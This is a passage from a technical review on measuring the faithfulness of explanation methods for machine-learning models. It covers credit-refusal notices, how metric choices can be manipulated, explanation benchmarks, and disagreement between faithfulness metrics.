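How to group factors is also an open choice. Sudjianto and Burakov describe two fields that record the same delinquency, so that averaging over orders gives each field half of the delinquency's effect. If a bank treated two such fields as separate factors in the example above, delinquency's 3 would become 1.5 and 1.5. Inquiries would then rank first, with history and utilisation tied for second, and a notice with two reasons would not mention delinquency. The bank could avoid this by grouping fields that describe the same thing, but it would have to judge how closely related they must be.

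The setting does not determine how to treat joint effects. Dividing them avoids counting the same effect twice, which suits a notice meant to apportion responsibility. A notice meant to help applicants should perhaps favour the changes that matter most, and an applicant can pay down a card more easily than lengthen a credit history. But the notice is also meant to discourage discrimination by making creditors state their real reasons, and what the applicant can change is irrelevant to that purpose. Shanklin and colleagues do not resolve this conflict, and they leave the assessment and aggregation rules for later work.

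Some of the difficulty comes from the notice being short. If it gave four reasons, it would name every factor in the example, and their order would matter much less. But a real model usually has many more factors than a notice can list.

### Judging explanations by decisions alone

If the use determines the test, it may seem simpler to measure usefulness instead of faithfulness. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proposes valuing an explanation by how much it improves decisions on a specified task. The paper cites an analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, in which explanations did not significantly improve decision quality.

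Guo and colleagues' method requires a set of possible actions, an unknown fact about the world, and a score for each action given that fact. For example, a doctor might be deciding whether to order a biopsy without knowing whether the patient is ill. The method first calculates how much better an ideal decision-maker would score with all the information about the patient than with only the knowledge of how common the disease is. In their example, the difference is about 0.12, or a quarter of the score without patient information. This is the most that any explanation could add. They then measure how much of that gain people miss without an explanation, and how much people's decisions improve when they see one.

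They also prove that an explanation adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker who already has the model's inputs and prediction, because the explanation is calculated from them. An explanation helps only by making that information easier for real people to use.

This approach suits some purposes of a credit notice. If the unknown fact is whether paying down a card would lead to approval, a false account of the model will usually lead to worse decisions, so the approach indirectly favours accurate explanations. It is much less suited to discouraging discrimination. A bank that refused someone because of a protected characteristic could cite credit utilisation instead, and the applicant might benefit from paying down the card. The notice would be useful but false, which is what the law is meant to prevent. The approach can show whether an explanation is worth giving, but it cannot replace a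 test of faithfulness for a legal notice.

### Choosing the flattering specification

If each use can have its own definition of faithfulness, the provider of an explanation can search for the definition that makes its method look best. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, showed that this takes little effort. They scored three attribution methods for image classifiers by removing pixels, starting with those each method ranked most important, and measuring the area under the curve of the classifier's score. A lower area counts as more faithful.

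On handwritten digits, the Saliency method did best when random noise replaced the pixels, scoring 20.23 against 25.19 for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), where lower is better. When the researchers blurred the pixels instead, LRP did best, with 19.31 against 22.96. Both ways of removing pixels are common in published work.

They then searched 18 combinations of ordinary settings for those that most favoured a chosen method. On chest X-rays, they could make any of the three methods come first, though two of the wins were narrow (19.61 against 19.99, and 19.55 against 19.95). On a large set of everyday photographs, Saliency stayed ahead whichever method they tried to favour. How easily a result can be manipulated therefore varies a good deal with the data.

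As a defence, Wickstrøm and colleagues rank the methods under every setting and average the ranks. Someone still has to decide which settings to include, and the result depends on which methods are in the comparison. The average also gives equal weight to settings that may be irrelevant to the intended use. For example, if a credit notice is tested against approved applicants, also scoring it against a blank application would add nothing.

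Shanklin and colleagues instead ask providers to publish the specification together with its justification. A regulator could then object to a reference applicant far above the cut-off, or to a grouping that splits one delinquency in two. This is an advantage over a bare score labelled "faithfulness", which depends on the same choices without disclosing them. But a provider could try many specifications and justify whichever one made its method look good, so it must fix the specification before seeing the results, as with a threshold or a region.

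Some choices also have no clear justification. The purpose of a credit notice gives a reason to compare the applicant with someone who was approved, but it is hard to think of any purpose that would favour noise over blurring as a way to remove features from a picture of a handwritten digit. Shanklin and colleagues allow that the removal method may sometimes be a source of measurement error rather than part of the specification. Where there is no reason to prefer one setting over another, a provider should at least report whether switching between them changes the ranking.

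How readers interpret an explanation could limit the choice further. If most applicants understand "principal reasons" as the things they should fix, a bank could not defend a test that ignores the effect of fixing them. Researchers could ask applicants what they think a notice claims. This would not break Jacovi and Goldberg's rule against human judgements of quality, because applicants would only interpret the notice, and researchers would still check its accuracy against the model's behaviour.

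Banks currently have little obligation to disclose how they select the reasons in a refusal notice. The CFPB's comment permits several methods and does not require creditors to publish the one they use. An auditor with access to the model could recompute the reasons for the same refusals with a different reference or treatment of joint effects, then ask the bank to justify every notice whose reasons changed. An applicant cannot run this check with only the notice.

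## The view that one shared benchmark is within reach

If every bank and researcher uses a different test of faithfulness, nobody can combine their results. One researcher may delete words from film reviews and find that LIME does best, while another blurs X-rays and finds that LRP does best. Readers can't tell whether the difference comes from the methods, the data or the tests. Researchers may also know which method they want to promote when they choose a test, and Wickstrøm and colleagues showed how much they can raise that method's score by choosing among ordinary settings.

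A shared benchmark would test new and older methods on the same models and data, with the same metrics. Authors could no longer choose the settings, and anyone could rerun the comparison. The metrics would not have to be perfect. If someone found a fault in a shared test, everyone would know which results it affected, whereas a fault in one of hundreds of private tests may go unnoticed.

*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of automatic tests for explanations, found 362 publications that proposed a metric or a variant of one. It left out papers that only reused existing metrics.

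### What the early benchmarks fixed

DeYoung and colleagues hoped that *ERASER* would do for explanations what GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language tasks, had done for language models. They fixed the texts, the human markings and the formulas. The seven datasets ranged from sentence pairs averaging 16 words and punctuation marks to reports of medical trials averaging nearly 4,800. They called their public table of scores a "results board" to avoid favoring any one metric, and they released the test data partly because they did not think the choice of metrics was settled.

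No method was best overall in the first results. Attention agreed best with the human markings on five of the seven datasets, while LIME had the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores on six.

ERASER left the choice of model open, so two entries could differ in comprehensiveness because of their models rather than their explanations, a problem Edin and colleagues later measured. DeYoung and colleagues also considered the rationales of two-part models faithful by construction, so they reported only how well those rationales agreed with human markings. For these models the benchmark therefore measured only plausibility, although such a rationale can hide the real reason for a prediction, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's example of a review about Iran.

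*OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) also fixed the models, supplying two trained models for each of eight datasets. Seven of the datasets were real and covered subjects such as credit, income and heart disease. The paper compared six attribution methods with a random baseline and published leaderboards. All the data were tabular, with no text or images.

Even with all this fixed, the metrics depended on a decision about what an explanation should mean. One model was a logistic regression trained on applications for home-equity credit. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Plain gradients matched the "ground truth" perfectly, while SHAP shared only 19.5% of its top features with it, little better than the 14.9% for random scores. The ground truth was evidently the model's weights, which are also what the gradient of a logistic regression measures.

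The leaderboard penalised SHAP for measuring a different quantity from the gradient. For a model like this, SHAP multiplies each weight by the difference between the applicant's value and the average. If income has a large weight but an applicant's income is exactly average, the gradient gives income a high score because a change in income would change the result a lot. SHAP gives it zero because this applicant's income did not move the result away from the average. Both scores are accurate, but a bank may need the SHAP score to explain in a notice why it refused this applicant.

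Agarwal and colleagues also compared scores for men and women, which is a step towards grading by region. Several methods were less faithful for one group than the other, most notably SHAP and Gradient × Input (the gradient multiplied by the feature's value) on the income data.

### M4 and its three kinds of metric

In *M4*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) applied one set of metrics to both images and text. They used nine image networks with 5,000 photographs, and five language models with film reviews. They sorted the metrics by where the correct answer comes from.

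- **No ground truth.** MoRF ("most relevant first") removes features from most to least important and averages the fall in the model's score. ABPC also removes them in the opposite order and averages the gap between the two curves. INFD is infidelity.
- **Pseudo ground truth.** PScore takes the explanations that one method gives for several models on the same input, averages them, and measures how closely each explanation resembles the average.
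- **Synthetic ground truth.** SynScore requires retraining the models on photographs with painted patches that change the correct label. The model has to use the patch, so an accurate explanation should point to it.

PScore is the hardest to defend as a measure of faithfulness. If eight networks recognise a dog by its head and the ninth by the grass behind it, an accurate explanation of the ninth will get a low score because it differs from the rest. Li and colleagues require the models to be well trained, but well-trained models can still rely on different features.

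The table shows results for one image network, ResNet-50. GradCAM highlights regions of an image using the network's last layers. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one, and SmoothGrad averages it over noisy copies of the image.

| Metric | GradCAM | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad | Random patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoRF (higher is better) | 0.628 | 0.709 | 0.701 | 0.596 |
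| ABPC (higher is better) | 0.424 | 0.377 | 0.369 | 0.007 |
| PScore (higher is better) | 0.835 | 0.812 | 0.820 | – |
| INFD (lower is better) | 2.496 | 2.373 | 2.323 | 3.039 |
| SynScore (higher is better) | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.077 |

Every method scored better than the random patches, but none scored best on all five metrics. GradCAM's lead over random was small on MoRF because removing patches in any order damages a photograph. ABPC subtracts most of that general damage.

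Across all the models and methods, MoRF and ABPC had a correlation of only 0.29, although MoRF is half of ABPC's calculation. The highest correlation was 0.58, between ABPC and PScore. PScore and INFD had a correlation of −0.59, which also indicates agreement because a lower INFD is better. MoRF had almost no correlation with either PScore or INFD. Li and colleagues did not expect any single group of metrics to measure faithfulness accurately, and they recommended using the existing metrics together until better ones appeared.

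### Benchmarks since 2025

*EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) is a more recent tool for text classifiers, with eight attribution methods and three datasets. It keeps two of ERASER's datasets and all three of its measures of agreement with people, but replaces its versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Dhaini and colleagues argue that deleting whole words gives inaccurate results, so their "soft" versions randomly blank out part of each word's internal representation, in proportion to the word's importance. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores from 2020 and 2025 therefore can't be compared, even on the same film reviews.

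In their own test on film reviews, DeepLift gave the most faithful explanations overall, SHAP the most plausible, and Integrated Gradients the simplest. They conclude that users should choose a method by the property they care about most. Users can also run the tests on their own classifier, which matters to a hospital whose model isn't on a public leaderboard.

Dembinsky and colleagues show that the field is far from agreeing on a standard. They sorted the metrics from the 362 publications into 41 groups, of which 18 directly measure how well an explanation reflects the model's reasoning and three do so partly. The largest group, with 119 references, compares explanations with a supposedly correct answer. Some of those answers are human markings, and Dembinsky and colleagues warn that comparing explanations with them may measure plausibility instead of faithfulness. Only two of the 41 groups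 had been used on explanations written in words. The reviewers found few clear thresholds for a good score and no agreed way to combine scores, and they did not run the metrics to compare them.

Later papers often borrow a benchmark's formulas without using the benchmark. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* cites ERASER for its two metrics but counts how often the label changes and sets its own rule for how many words to remove. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) applies ERASER's two formulas to its own specially trained models. It swaps its written descriptions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and it measures the probability of the correct label, whereas ERASER uses the predicted label.

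Newer benchmarks also cover other kinds of explanation, such as chains of thought in FaithCoT-Bench. *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) still describes researchers as trying to create standard frameworks and benchmarks for explanations.

### DeepFaith and the claim of one best explanation

A shared benchmark would be much simpler if one explanation could score best on every metric. In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue that this is possible for ten common metrics. They presented a later version at ICLR as *Learning for Highly Faithful Explainability* (2026).

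They first write the ten metrics in one notation. Four of them check whether the features that an attribution calls important are the ones whose removal matters:

score = τ[total importance of the features in I, effect of removing I]

Here I is a set of features, the calculation covers many such sets, and τ is a correlation. The other six use only the order of importance, removing or restoring features in that order and tracking the model's output.

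The argument then starts from an attribution that achieves the highest possible τ for every input and every collection of sets. By definition, it is the best on the first four metrics. Guo, Ding and colleagues prove that if this attribution gives the features in set A at least as much total importance as those in set B, removing A must have at least as large an effect. Removing the features from most to least important therefore has the greatest possible effect at every step, so the attribution is also the best on the other six metrics.

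This holds only if all the metrics use the same correlation and the same measure of effect. Importance scores must also lie between 0 and 1, so an attribution cannot show that a word counted against the answer. Above all, the attribution must exist. The 2025 proposition assumes that it does, although the 2026 slides say this has been proved.

For many models no such attribution exists. Suppose a classifier of film reviews adds up a fixed contribution from each word, with "superb" raising the score by 0.30, "thin" lowering it by 0.30 and "acting" raising it by 0.05. Suppose also that the effect of removing words is the absolute change in the score, one of the measures Guo, Ding and colleagues suggest. Removing "superb" has a larger effect than removing "acting", so "superb" must have the higher importance. Removing "superb" and "thin" together has no effect, so their total importance must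 be lower than that of "acting". No importance scores between 0 and 1 can satisfy both requirements, even though the words do not interact.

The optimality claim is therefore compatible with Shanklin and colleagues' proof that metrics can rank explanations in opposite orders. Their four-feature model also fails the condition, because removing the two features that matter most individually lowers the score less than removing the other two.

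DeepFaith also removes one source of conflict by replacing infidelity's squared error with a correlation, which ignores the scale of an attribution.

### What DeepFaith achieved

No formula gives the best attribution, so Guo, Ding and colleagues train a network to approximate it.

1. Run up to 14 existing explanation methods on each input.
2. Discard near-duplicates, along with any explanation that falls below a cut-off on any of the ten metrics.
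3. Train the network to reproduce the explanations that remain.
4. Gradually shift the training towards maximising τ.

For one image model, the trained network took about 3 milliseconds per photograph, compared with 121 for LIME. But it does not query the original model when it explains an output, so if a hospital updated its classifier, the network's explanations would still describe the old one until someone retrained the network.

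DeepFaith was tested on 12 combinations of model and dataset, covering images, text and tables, and each method's rank was averaged over the ten metrics. DeepFaith had the best average in ten cases and tied for the best in two. Its averages ranged from 1.8 on the tables to 4.4 on two of the photograph tasks, where it was compared with 14 other methods. A method that was best on every metric would average 1, so in every task some other method beat DeepFaith on at least one metric. The ranks published in 2025 therefore do not support the claim in the abstract of *Learning for Highly Faithful Explainability* that the method outperforms all earlier ones on all the metrics.

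On one of the four main metrics, where a perfect correlation would be 1, DeepFaith reached 0.788 on a health survey but only 0.026 for one of the photograph models. Either the training stopped well short of the best attribution, or no attribution does much better on that model. When they trained the network only to maximise τ, without imitating existing methods, it did worse on all ten metrics in each of the four tasks they describe. They attribute this to training that failed to converge. In practice, DeepFaith depends heavily on the older methods it imitates.

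### Training on the test

DeepFaith uses the same ten metrics to select its training examples and to score the results, an advantage the competing methods did not have. Dembinsky and colleagues warn about this circularity in other explanation methods, citing Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. The same concern applies to *FaithLM* (2026), which produces explanations in words and repeatedly rewrites both the explanation and the prompt behind it to raise its own faithfulness score.

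Optimising for a metric is reasonable if the metric measures exactly what a user wants to know. An explainer trained on such a metric has learned the right task and can be tested on the same metric with new inputs, just as a classifier trained for accuracy can be tested for accuracy on new examples. DeepFaith's evaluation did use held-out inputs, but these show only whether the network memorised its training examples. If a metric gives an explanation a high score because of a quirk in how the model reacts to damaged inputs, the network can learn to exploit that quirk on new inputs too.

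A fairer comparison would also hold back some of the metrics from training. For example, researchers could train on metrics that remove features and test on a model whose reasoning they already know. The held-back metrics would have to differ in kind from the training metrics, since several of DeepFaith's ten are close variants and a gain on one will often produce a gain on another. FaithLM reports that its explanations also came closer to human ones, but that is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

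### One ranking or a profile of scores

To find the best method overall, Li and colleagues combined M4's five metrics. They rescaled each metric so that the scores of the methods tested on a model had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, reversed INFD, and added up the results. On ResNet-50, GradCAM came first with 1.2, followed by Integrated Gradients with −0.5 and SmoothGrad with −0.7.

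GradCAM leads because of SynScore, on which the three methods scored 1.000, 0.999 and 0.998. All three found the patches almost perfectly, but rescaling gave the 0.002 gap as much weight as any other in the table. Without SynScore, the totals are about 0.0 for GradCAM, −0.5 for Integrated Gradients and 0.5 for SmoothGrad, which moves SmoothGrad from last place to first.

The ranking also depends on the model. GradCAM came last of the three methods on ResNet-101, a deeper version of ResNet-50. Someone who used a public ResNet-50 leaderboard to choose a method for ResNet-101 could have chosen the worst of the three.

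A benchmark could instead report a separate score for each task, region and specification. In this invented example, a hospital compares two explanation methods on its notes about diabetes. Each number is how much the method outscores a random ordering of the words, so higher is better.

| Notes | Question | Method P | Method Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the disease | Does removing the highlighted words change the answer? | 0.40 | 0.25 |
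| Name the disease | Are the highlighted words enough for the answer? | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Do not name it | Does removing the highlighted words change the answer? | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Do not name it | Are the highlighted words enough for the answer? | 0.25 | 0.10 |

Method P has the higher average, 0.25 against 0.225, and would come first in a single ranking. But a doctor who wants to know what the answer depended on when the notes never mention diabetes should use method Q. The average weights all four rows equally, although this doctor needs only the third.

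Small technical choices can also need their own rows in a benchmark table. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) compares two versions of SHAP, one fitted to a model's probabilities and the other to its log-odds. The log-odds version was significantly better when the test measured changes in log-odds, but the two were indistinguishable when it measured changes in probability. If a table labeled both results "faithfulness", readers couldn't see that they differ because the tests measured different quantities.

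Some recent work would make such rows easier to define. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls an attribution faithful only with respect to a named model, a family of changes to the input and a margin of error. It also requires the model to have been trained on inputs changed in those ways. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that researchers measure faithfulness in several non-equivalent ways, and provides a checklist for reporting.

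A profile gives developers back some of the freedom to pick favorable results that a benchmark was supposed to remove. Suppose ten equally good methods compete in 60 rows, and chance decides each winner independently. Each method would win six rows on average and have a 99.8% chance of winning at least one, so almost every developer could advertise a first place. To prevent this, as with regions and specifications, users would have to choose their rows in advance, and the benchmark would have to publish every row.

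Methods can still be ranked within one row of a profile, because they are all tested on the same question about the same model. A method that beats another in every row also ranks higher overall, however the rows are weighted. In M4's table, the three real methods all beat the random patches on every metric where there is a score to compare, but none of the three beats another on all five metrics.

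## How far the metrics disagree, and how much comes from altering the input

Each of the three attribution methods in M4's table came first on at least one of the five metrics. Better technique could remove such conflicts if they come from measurement error, but not if the metrics measure different things. Shanklin and colleagues proved with an invented model that the second kind of conflict is possible. Only tests on real models can show how much each cause matters.

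### Disagreement on real models

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, took their reliability tests from psychology. They applied four attribution methods to a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, and also tested an edge detector, which traces the outlines in a picture without using the network. One metric was MoRF, which M4 also used. A second, LeRF ("least relevant first"), reversed the order, so a smaller fall in the network's score was better. A third replaced one pixel at a time and correlated each pixel's importance with the effect of replacing it. They ran every metric twice, once replacing pixels with the average colour of the dataset and once with random colours.

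On MoRF, Gradient × Input came first when pixels were replaced with the average colour, and SHAP came first when they were replaced with random colours. LeRF roughly reversed the ranking and gave the edge detector the best score, although an edge detector can't describe how any network works.

Tomsett and colleagues trace the reversal to two causes. The first is faulty measurement. Painting the pixels along an edge in the average colour changes the contrast but leaves the edge visible, so the test fails to remove it. The second is the definition of "least relevant". SHAP and Gradient × Input give negative scores to pixels that counted against the answer, and the LeRF test replaced those pixels before the ones with scores near zero. If "least relevant" meant "closest to zero", the test would have replaced the pixels with scores near zero first.

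They also checked whether a metric ranked the methods in the same order on every picture, using a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha.

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means the same ranking of methods on every picture, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Researchers often treat anything below 0.65 as unreliable, and the highest value in the study was 0.48. Some of this inconsistency may be real, since one method could be more faithful on frogs and another on ships. But switching from the average colour to random colours cut the 0.48 to 0.22 on the same pictures and explanations, so that drop must come from the measurement.

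Changing the metric mattered more than changing the colour. For a given method, MoRF scores with the two kinds of colour had a rank correlation of 0.57 to 0.77 across the pictures, while the correlation between MoRF and the single-pixel metric was only 0.00 to 0.34. Noise may explain part of the low correlation, because the single-pixel metric sampled 100 of the 1,024 pixels in each picture. Tomsett and colleagues studied one network and one dataset, and they present the results as an illustration of what can go wrong.

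Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, compared three metrics on five tabular datasets and found little agreement in how they ranked explanations. One metric, bottleneck distance, measures how closely a set of explanations resembles the other sets in the comparison. Like M4's PScore, it rewards conformity, so its disagreement with the other two metrics is unsurprising. But those two also disagreed with each other, even though both alter the features that an explanation marks as important.

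One of those two was PGI, which adds noise to the top k features. On spam email data, first place shifted among three versions of Integrated Gradients as k increased. With one kind of noise, random numbers also scored better on PGI than one of the real explanations. Barr and colleagues then shuffled a growing share of correct explanations between inputs, which should make the score steadily worse. The PGI score did not get steadily worse, and a difference in definition does not easily explain that.

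Other researchers report conflicts for other kinds of model and explanation. Chan, Kong and Liang, in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, found that metrics for language models had "conflicting preferences". In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), two metrics for written explanations disagreed on 48% of cases in one question-answering dataset, averaged over four models. Two metrics that each passed explanations at random half the time would disagree on 50% of cases, but the rate expected by chance depends on how often each metric passes an explanation. For graph neural networks, which process linked items such as the atoms in a molecule, Shanklin and colleagues cite Azzolin and colleagues, who recommend setting a metric's parameters to suit the task and doubt that faithfulness is "a sensible design goal" for these networks.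 They also quote another study, which concluded that some faithfulness metrics "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios".

### Why an altered input can mislead

Tomsett and colleagues found evidence of a source of error that many of these metrics share. Across pictures, MoRF and LeRF scores were positively correlated for every method, with a correlation as high as 0.77 for SHAP. A high score is good on MoRF and bad on LeRF, so the pictures that made SHAP look good on one test tended to make it look bad on the other. This is probably because the network loses confidence in some pictures more easily than in others, whichever pixels change.

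Networks are trained on whole photographs and sentences, so blanking out pixels or deleting words produces an input unlike anything in the training data, and the network's score may fall for that reason alone. Suppose that deleting any two words from "A thin plot, but superb acting and a moving finale" lowers the classifier's score by 0.15 just because the result no longer reads like a review. If a two-word rationale has a comprehensiveness of 0.20, only 0.05 of that is due to the particular words it contains.

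Subtracting the score of a random rationale removes this damage if the damage is the same whichever words are deleted, but often it isn't. Deleting "superb" leaves "but acting and a moving finale", which still reads normally, while deleting "acting" leaves "but superb and a moving finale", which doesn't. If broken grammar lowers the score, "acting" will look more important than it is, and an average over random deletions can't correct for that.

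### Retraining the model

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed a more drastic remedy called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They compute an attribution for every training image, replace the pixels it ranks as most important, and train a new network from scratch on the altered images, so that altered inputs resemble its training data. If the attribution method found the right pixels, the new network should be much less accurate than the original.

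The objection to ROAR is that it tests a different model from the one being explained. In the film-review example, the second classifier relied on the word "finale". If researchers delete "finale" from every training review and retrain, the new classifier can learn from "superb" and "moving" instead and do almost as well. ROAR would record a small loss of accuracy and rate "finale" as unimportant, even though the original classifier depended on it. ROAR measures how much the removed features reveal about the correct label that the remaining ones do not, which depends more on the data than on the model being explained. It also evaluates only whole methods, not single explanations. Tomsett and colleagues left it out of their study partly for that reason and partly because of the computation it requires.

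Retraining can also introduce a new error. Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, note that the shape and position of a masked region can leak information. If a method highlights the dog in every photograph of a dog, blanking out those pixels leaves a dog-shaped hole, and a retrained network could learn to recognise the hole.

F-Fidelity (Zheng et al., 2025) is a milder version. It fine-tunes the original model on randomly masked inputs, so the masks carry no information from the explanation, and then runs the usual tests. The fine-tuned model is presumably closer to the original than a retrained one, but it may not reach its predictions in the same way. Basu and Chakraborty (2026) add in *ICE* that F-Fidelity needs access to the model's weights, so it can't be used on models that people can only query. *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023)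 proposes changing how image classifiers are trained to make the metrics more reliable. That avoids explaining the wrong model only if the developer deploys the model trained in the new way.

### Comparing each explanation with random ones

Basu and Chakraborty's method, ICE, compares a rationale with random sets of words of the same size, altering the input in the same way for both without changing the model. They first measure how much of the prediction is preserved when only the rationale remains.

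retention(R) = [s(R alone) − s(empty input)] / [s(x) − s(empty input)]

For the first film-review classifier, s(x) was 0.90 and the rationale "superb, moving" scored 0.84 alone. If an empty input scores 0.50, retention is 0.34 / 0.40 = 0.85. ICE then draws 50 random pairs of words from the review and calculates the retention of each. If the rationale beats 47 of them, its win rate is 47/50 = 94%, where 50% is chance level. The test also gives a p-value, the probability of doing this well by luck.

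p = (1 + number of random sets that do at least as well) / (number of random sets + 1)

Here p = (1 + 3) / 51 = 0.08, so a win rate of 94% on one short review is weak evidence. The lowest possible p, for a rationale that beats all 50 pairs, is 0.02. Basu and Chakraborty therefore average win rates over up to 500 examples.

They repeat the test, replacing the other words with text from other examples instead of deleting them, after filtering out words that give away a label. "Superb" and "moving" might then appear among phrases from a review of a different film. They test seven language models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, on four English tasks. The table shows some of the win rates for attention.

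| Model | Task | Other words deleted | Other words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | Does one sentence follow from another? | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 | Does one sentence follow from another? | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | Short film reviews | 68.4% | 59.6% |
| Mistral | News topics | 51.7% | 42.7% |
| Llama 3.2 | Long film reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| DeepSeek | Long film reviews | 84.6% | 80.5% |

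The first row is the 44-point gap that Basu and Chakraborty report in their abstract. It also changes which method to recommend, since for this model and task attention was slightly more faithful than gradients under deletion (86.4% against 83.7%) but far less faithful under replacement (42.6% against 83.4%). Both columns already include a comparison with random words altered in the same way, so random baselines alone don't remove the effect of the alteration.

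But that row is an outlier. Over the 21 combinations of model and task with short texts, deletion gave the higher win rate in 14, and the median gap was 1.7 points in deletion's favour. The mean gap was 4.6 points, or 2.7 without the Llama 3.2 result. On long reviews the pattern reversed for four of the seven models, perhaps because a long review still looks like a review when 80% of its words are replaced with other text, but not when they are deleted. Across all 28 combinations, the switch moved attention's win rate across 50% in only three, and in one of those the change was from 50.3% to 49.4%.

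Some ways of altering the input make bad tests. When Basu and Chakraborty replaced words in GPT-2's input with a marker for unknown words, attention's win rate on short reviews was 12.9%, compared with 59.8% when they deleted the words. They attribute this to degenerate outputs from the model. There is no reason to choose that test, so a disagreement it causes can be treated as measurement error.

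Comparison with random baselines also reveals failures that are not visible in a raw score. In 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and attribution method, the win rate under deletion was below 50%, so the highlighted words did worse than random ones. Fourteen of these involved gradients, which sometimes gave the most weight to a word such as "a" at the start of a review and ignored "gorgeous". Basu and Chakraborty call all 18 anti-faithful. Nine were within five points of 50%, roughly the margin of error on such win rates, so the label is too strong for about half of them. Only two were below 40%. Human markings would not have identified these failures. On the sentence task, three models' win rates barely correlated with how well the highlighted words matched the markings.

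A high raw score can also be hard to tell from luck. On short film reviews, LIME's explanations of BERT, an older language model, kept 0.617 of the prediction on average, the best of four methods. Only 11.4% of them were significantly better than random, and none were for the other three methods. Some of those methods' explanations may still have beaten chance, because with 100 random sets the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01. If the correction for multiple tests covered all 500 examples, at least 50 would have had to pass before any counted as significant.

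Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting at least two alterations, and they released a benchmark, ICEBench, with fixed versions of the datasets so others can repeat the tests. They treat agreement between alterations as strong evidence of faithfulness, but their check of this claim is partly circular because they seem to have labeled cases genuinely faithful on the basis of high win rates. Agreement does make it less likely that a result comes from the quirks of one alteration, though it can't reveal an error that both alterations share.

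### Replacing features with adversarial values

Hsieh and colleagues try to find better replacement values instead of comparing several kinds. Their method, AIM, makes an adversarial copy of the input by changing each feature slightly in the direction that most increases the model's error, then swaps values from that copy into the original.

1. Make the adversarial copy, allowing changes just large enough that the model does no better than chance on it.
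2. Copy its values into the features that the attribution ranks highest, in growing numbers up to half of the input, and record the model's accuracy.
3. Do the same starting from the lowest-ranked features.
4. Compare the two curves. A faithful attribution should produce a much larger fall in accuracy when its top features change first.

They compared AIM with two other replacements, zeros and values interpolated from neighbouring features, on photographs, sound recordings and recordings of brain activity (EEG). The results for images show that zeros can badly distort a comparison. The table gives averages over three datasets and three networks. Both measures are shares of the accuracy that full replacement would remove, and higher is better.

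| Replacement | Measure | GradCAM | Gradient | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | Accuracy lost, most important first | 0.762 | 0.826 | 0.763 |
| Zeros | Accuracy kept, least important first | 0.788 | 0.484 | 0.226 |
| Interpolated | Accuracy lost, most important first | 0.800 | 0.713 | 0.535 |
| Interpolated | Accuracy kept, least important first | 0.783 | 0.711 | 0.487 |
| Adversarial | Accuracy lost, most important first | 0.724 | 0.667 | 0.527 |
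| Adversarial | Accuracy kept, least important first | 0.808 | 0.694 | 0.473 |

When zeros replace the pixels, GradCAM scores worse than gradients and level with a random order on the first measure, but far better than both on the second. With either of the other replacements, GradCAM beats gradients on both measures and the conflict disappears. This may be because GradCAM marks one compact area, while gradients and random orders mark pixels scattered over the picture. Hundreds of scattered black dots may disrupt a network's prediction more than one black patch does.

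Hsieh and colleagues also ranked all the methods by each measure and correlated the two rankings for 48 combinations of dataset, network and feature type. By their count, AIM had the highest correlation in 30 of them. Averaging their published correlations is more informative than this count alone.

| Inputs | Combinations | Zeros | Interpolated | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 9 | −0.22 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
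| Audio | 12 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| EEG | 27 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| All | 48 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.71 |

Rankings became more consistent, though not in every case. On ImageNet, the largest collection of photographs in the study, interpolation gave more consistent rankings for all three networks. Hsieh and colleagues point out that consistent rankings can still be inaccurate, because interpolated values can leave enough of the original picture to make both measures wrong in the same way. They did not test language models.

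### The disagreement that remains

Switching from zeros to adversarial values raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.71, closing a little over half of the gap to perfect agreement (a score of 1). This is the best available estimate of how far improving the perturbation can reduce disagreement, but it covers only disagreement between the two orders of removal within one test. Some of the remaining gap must be noise, since several methods had nearly equal scores. Some may be genuine disagreement, since the two orders can conflict when features interact.

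The best method still depends on which of the three replacements is used. Hsieh and colleagues looked at six types of feature. For all six, the top method under AIM differed from the top method under either zeros or interpolation, while zeros and interpolation gave the same top method for four. The top methods were almost tied in a few of these comparisons, but not in all. On sound recordings shown as charts of frequency over time, plain gradients came first under interpolation, with a gap of 0.657 between the two accuracy curves. Under AIM the gap was 0.003, about the same as for a random order. Ranking features by the size of their gradients, ignoring sign, raised the gap under AIM to 0.427.

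Hsieh and colleagues take this as evidence that an attribution's size reflects the model's behaviour better than its sign does. AIM's design could also explain the result. An adversary moves each feature in whichever direction does harm, so a large negative gradient is as useful as a large positive one, and the test will favour attributions that treat the two alike.

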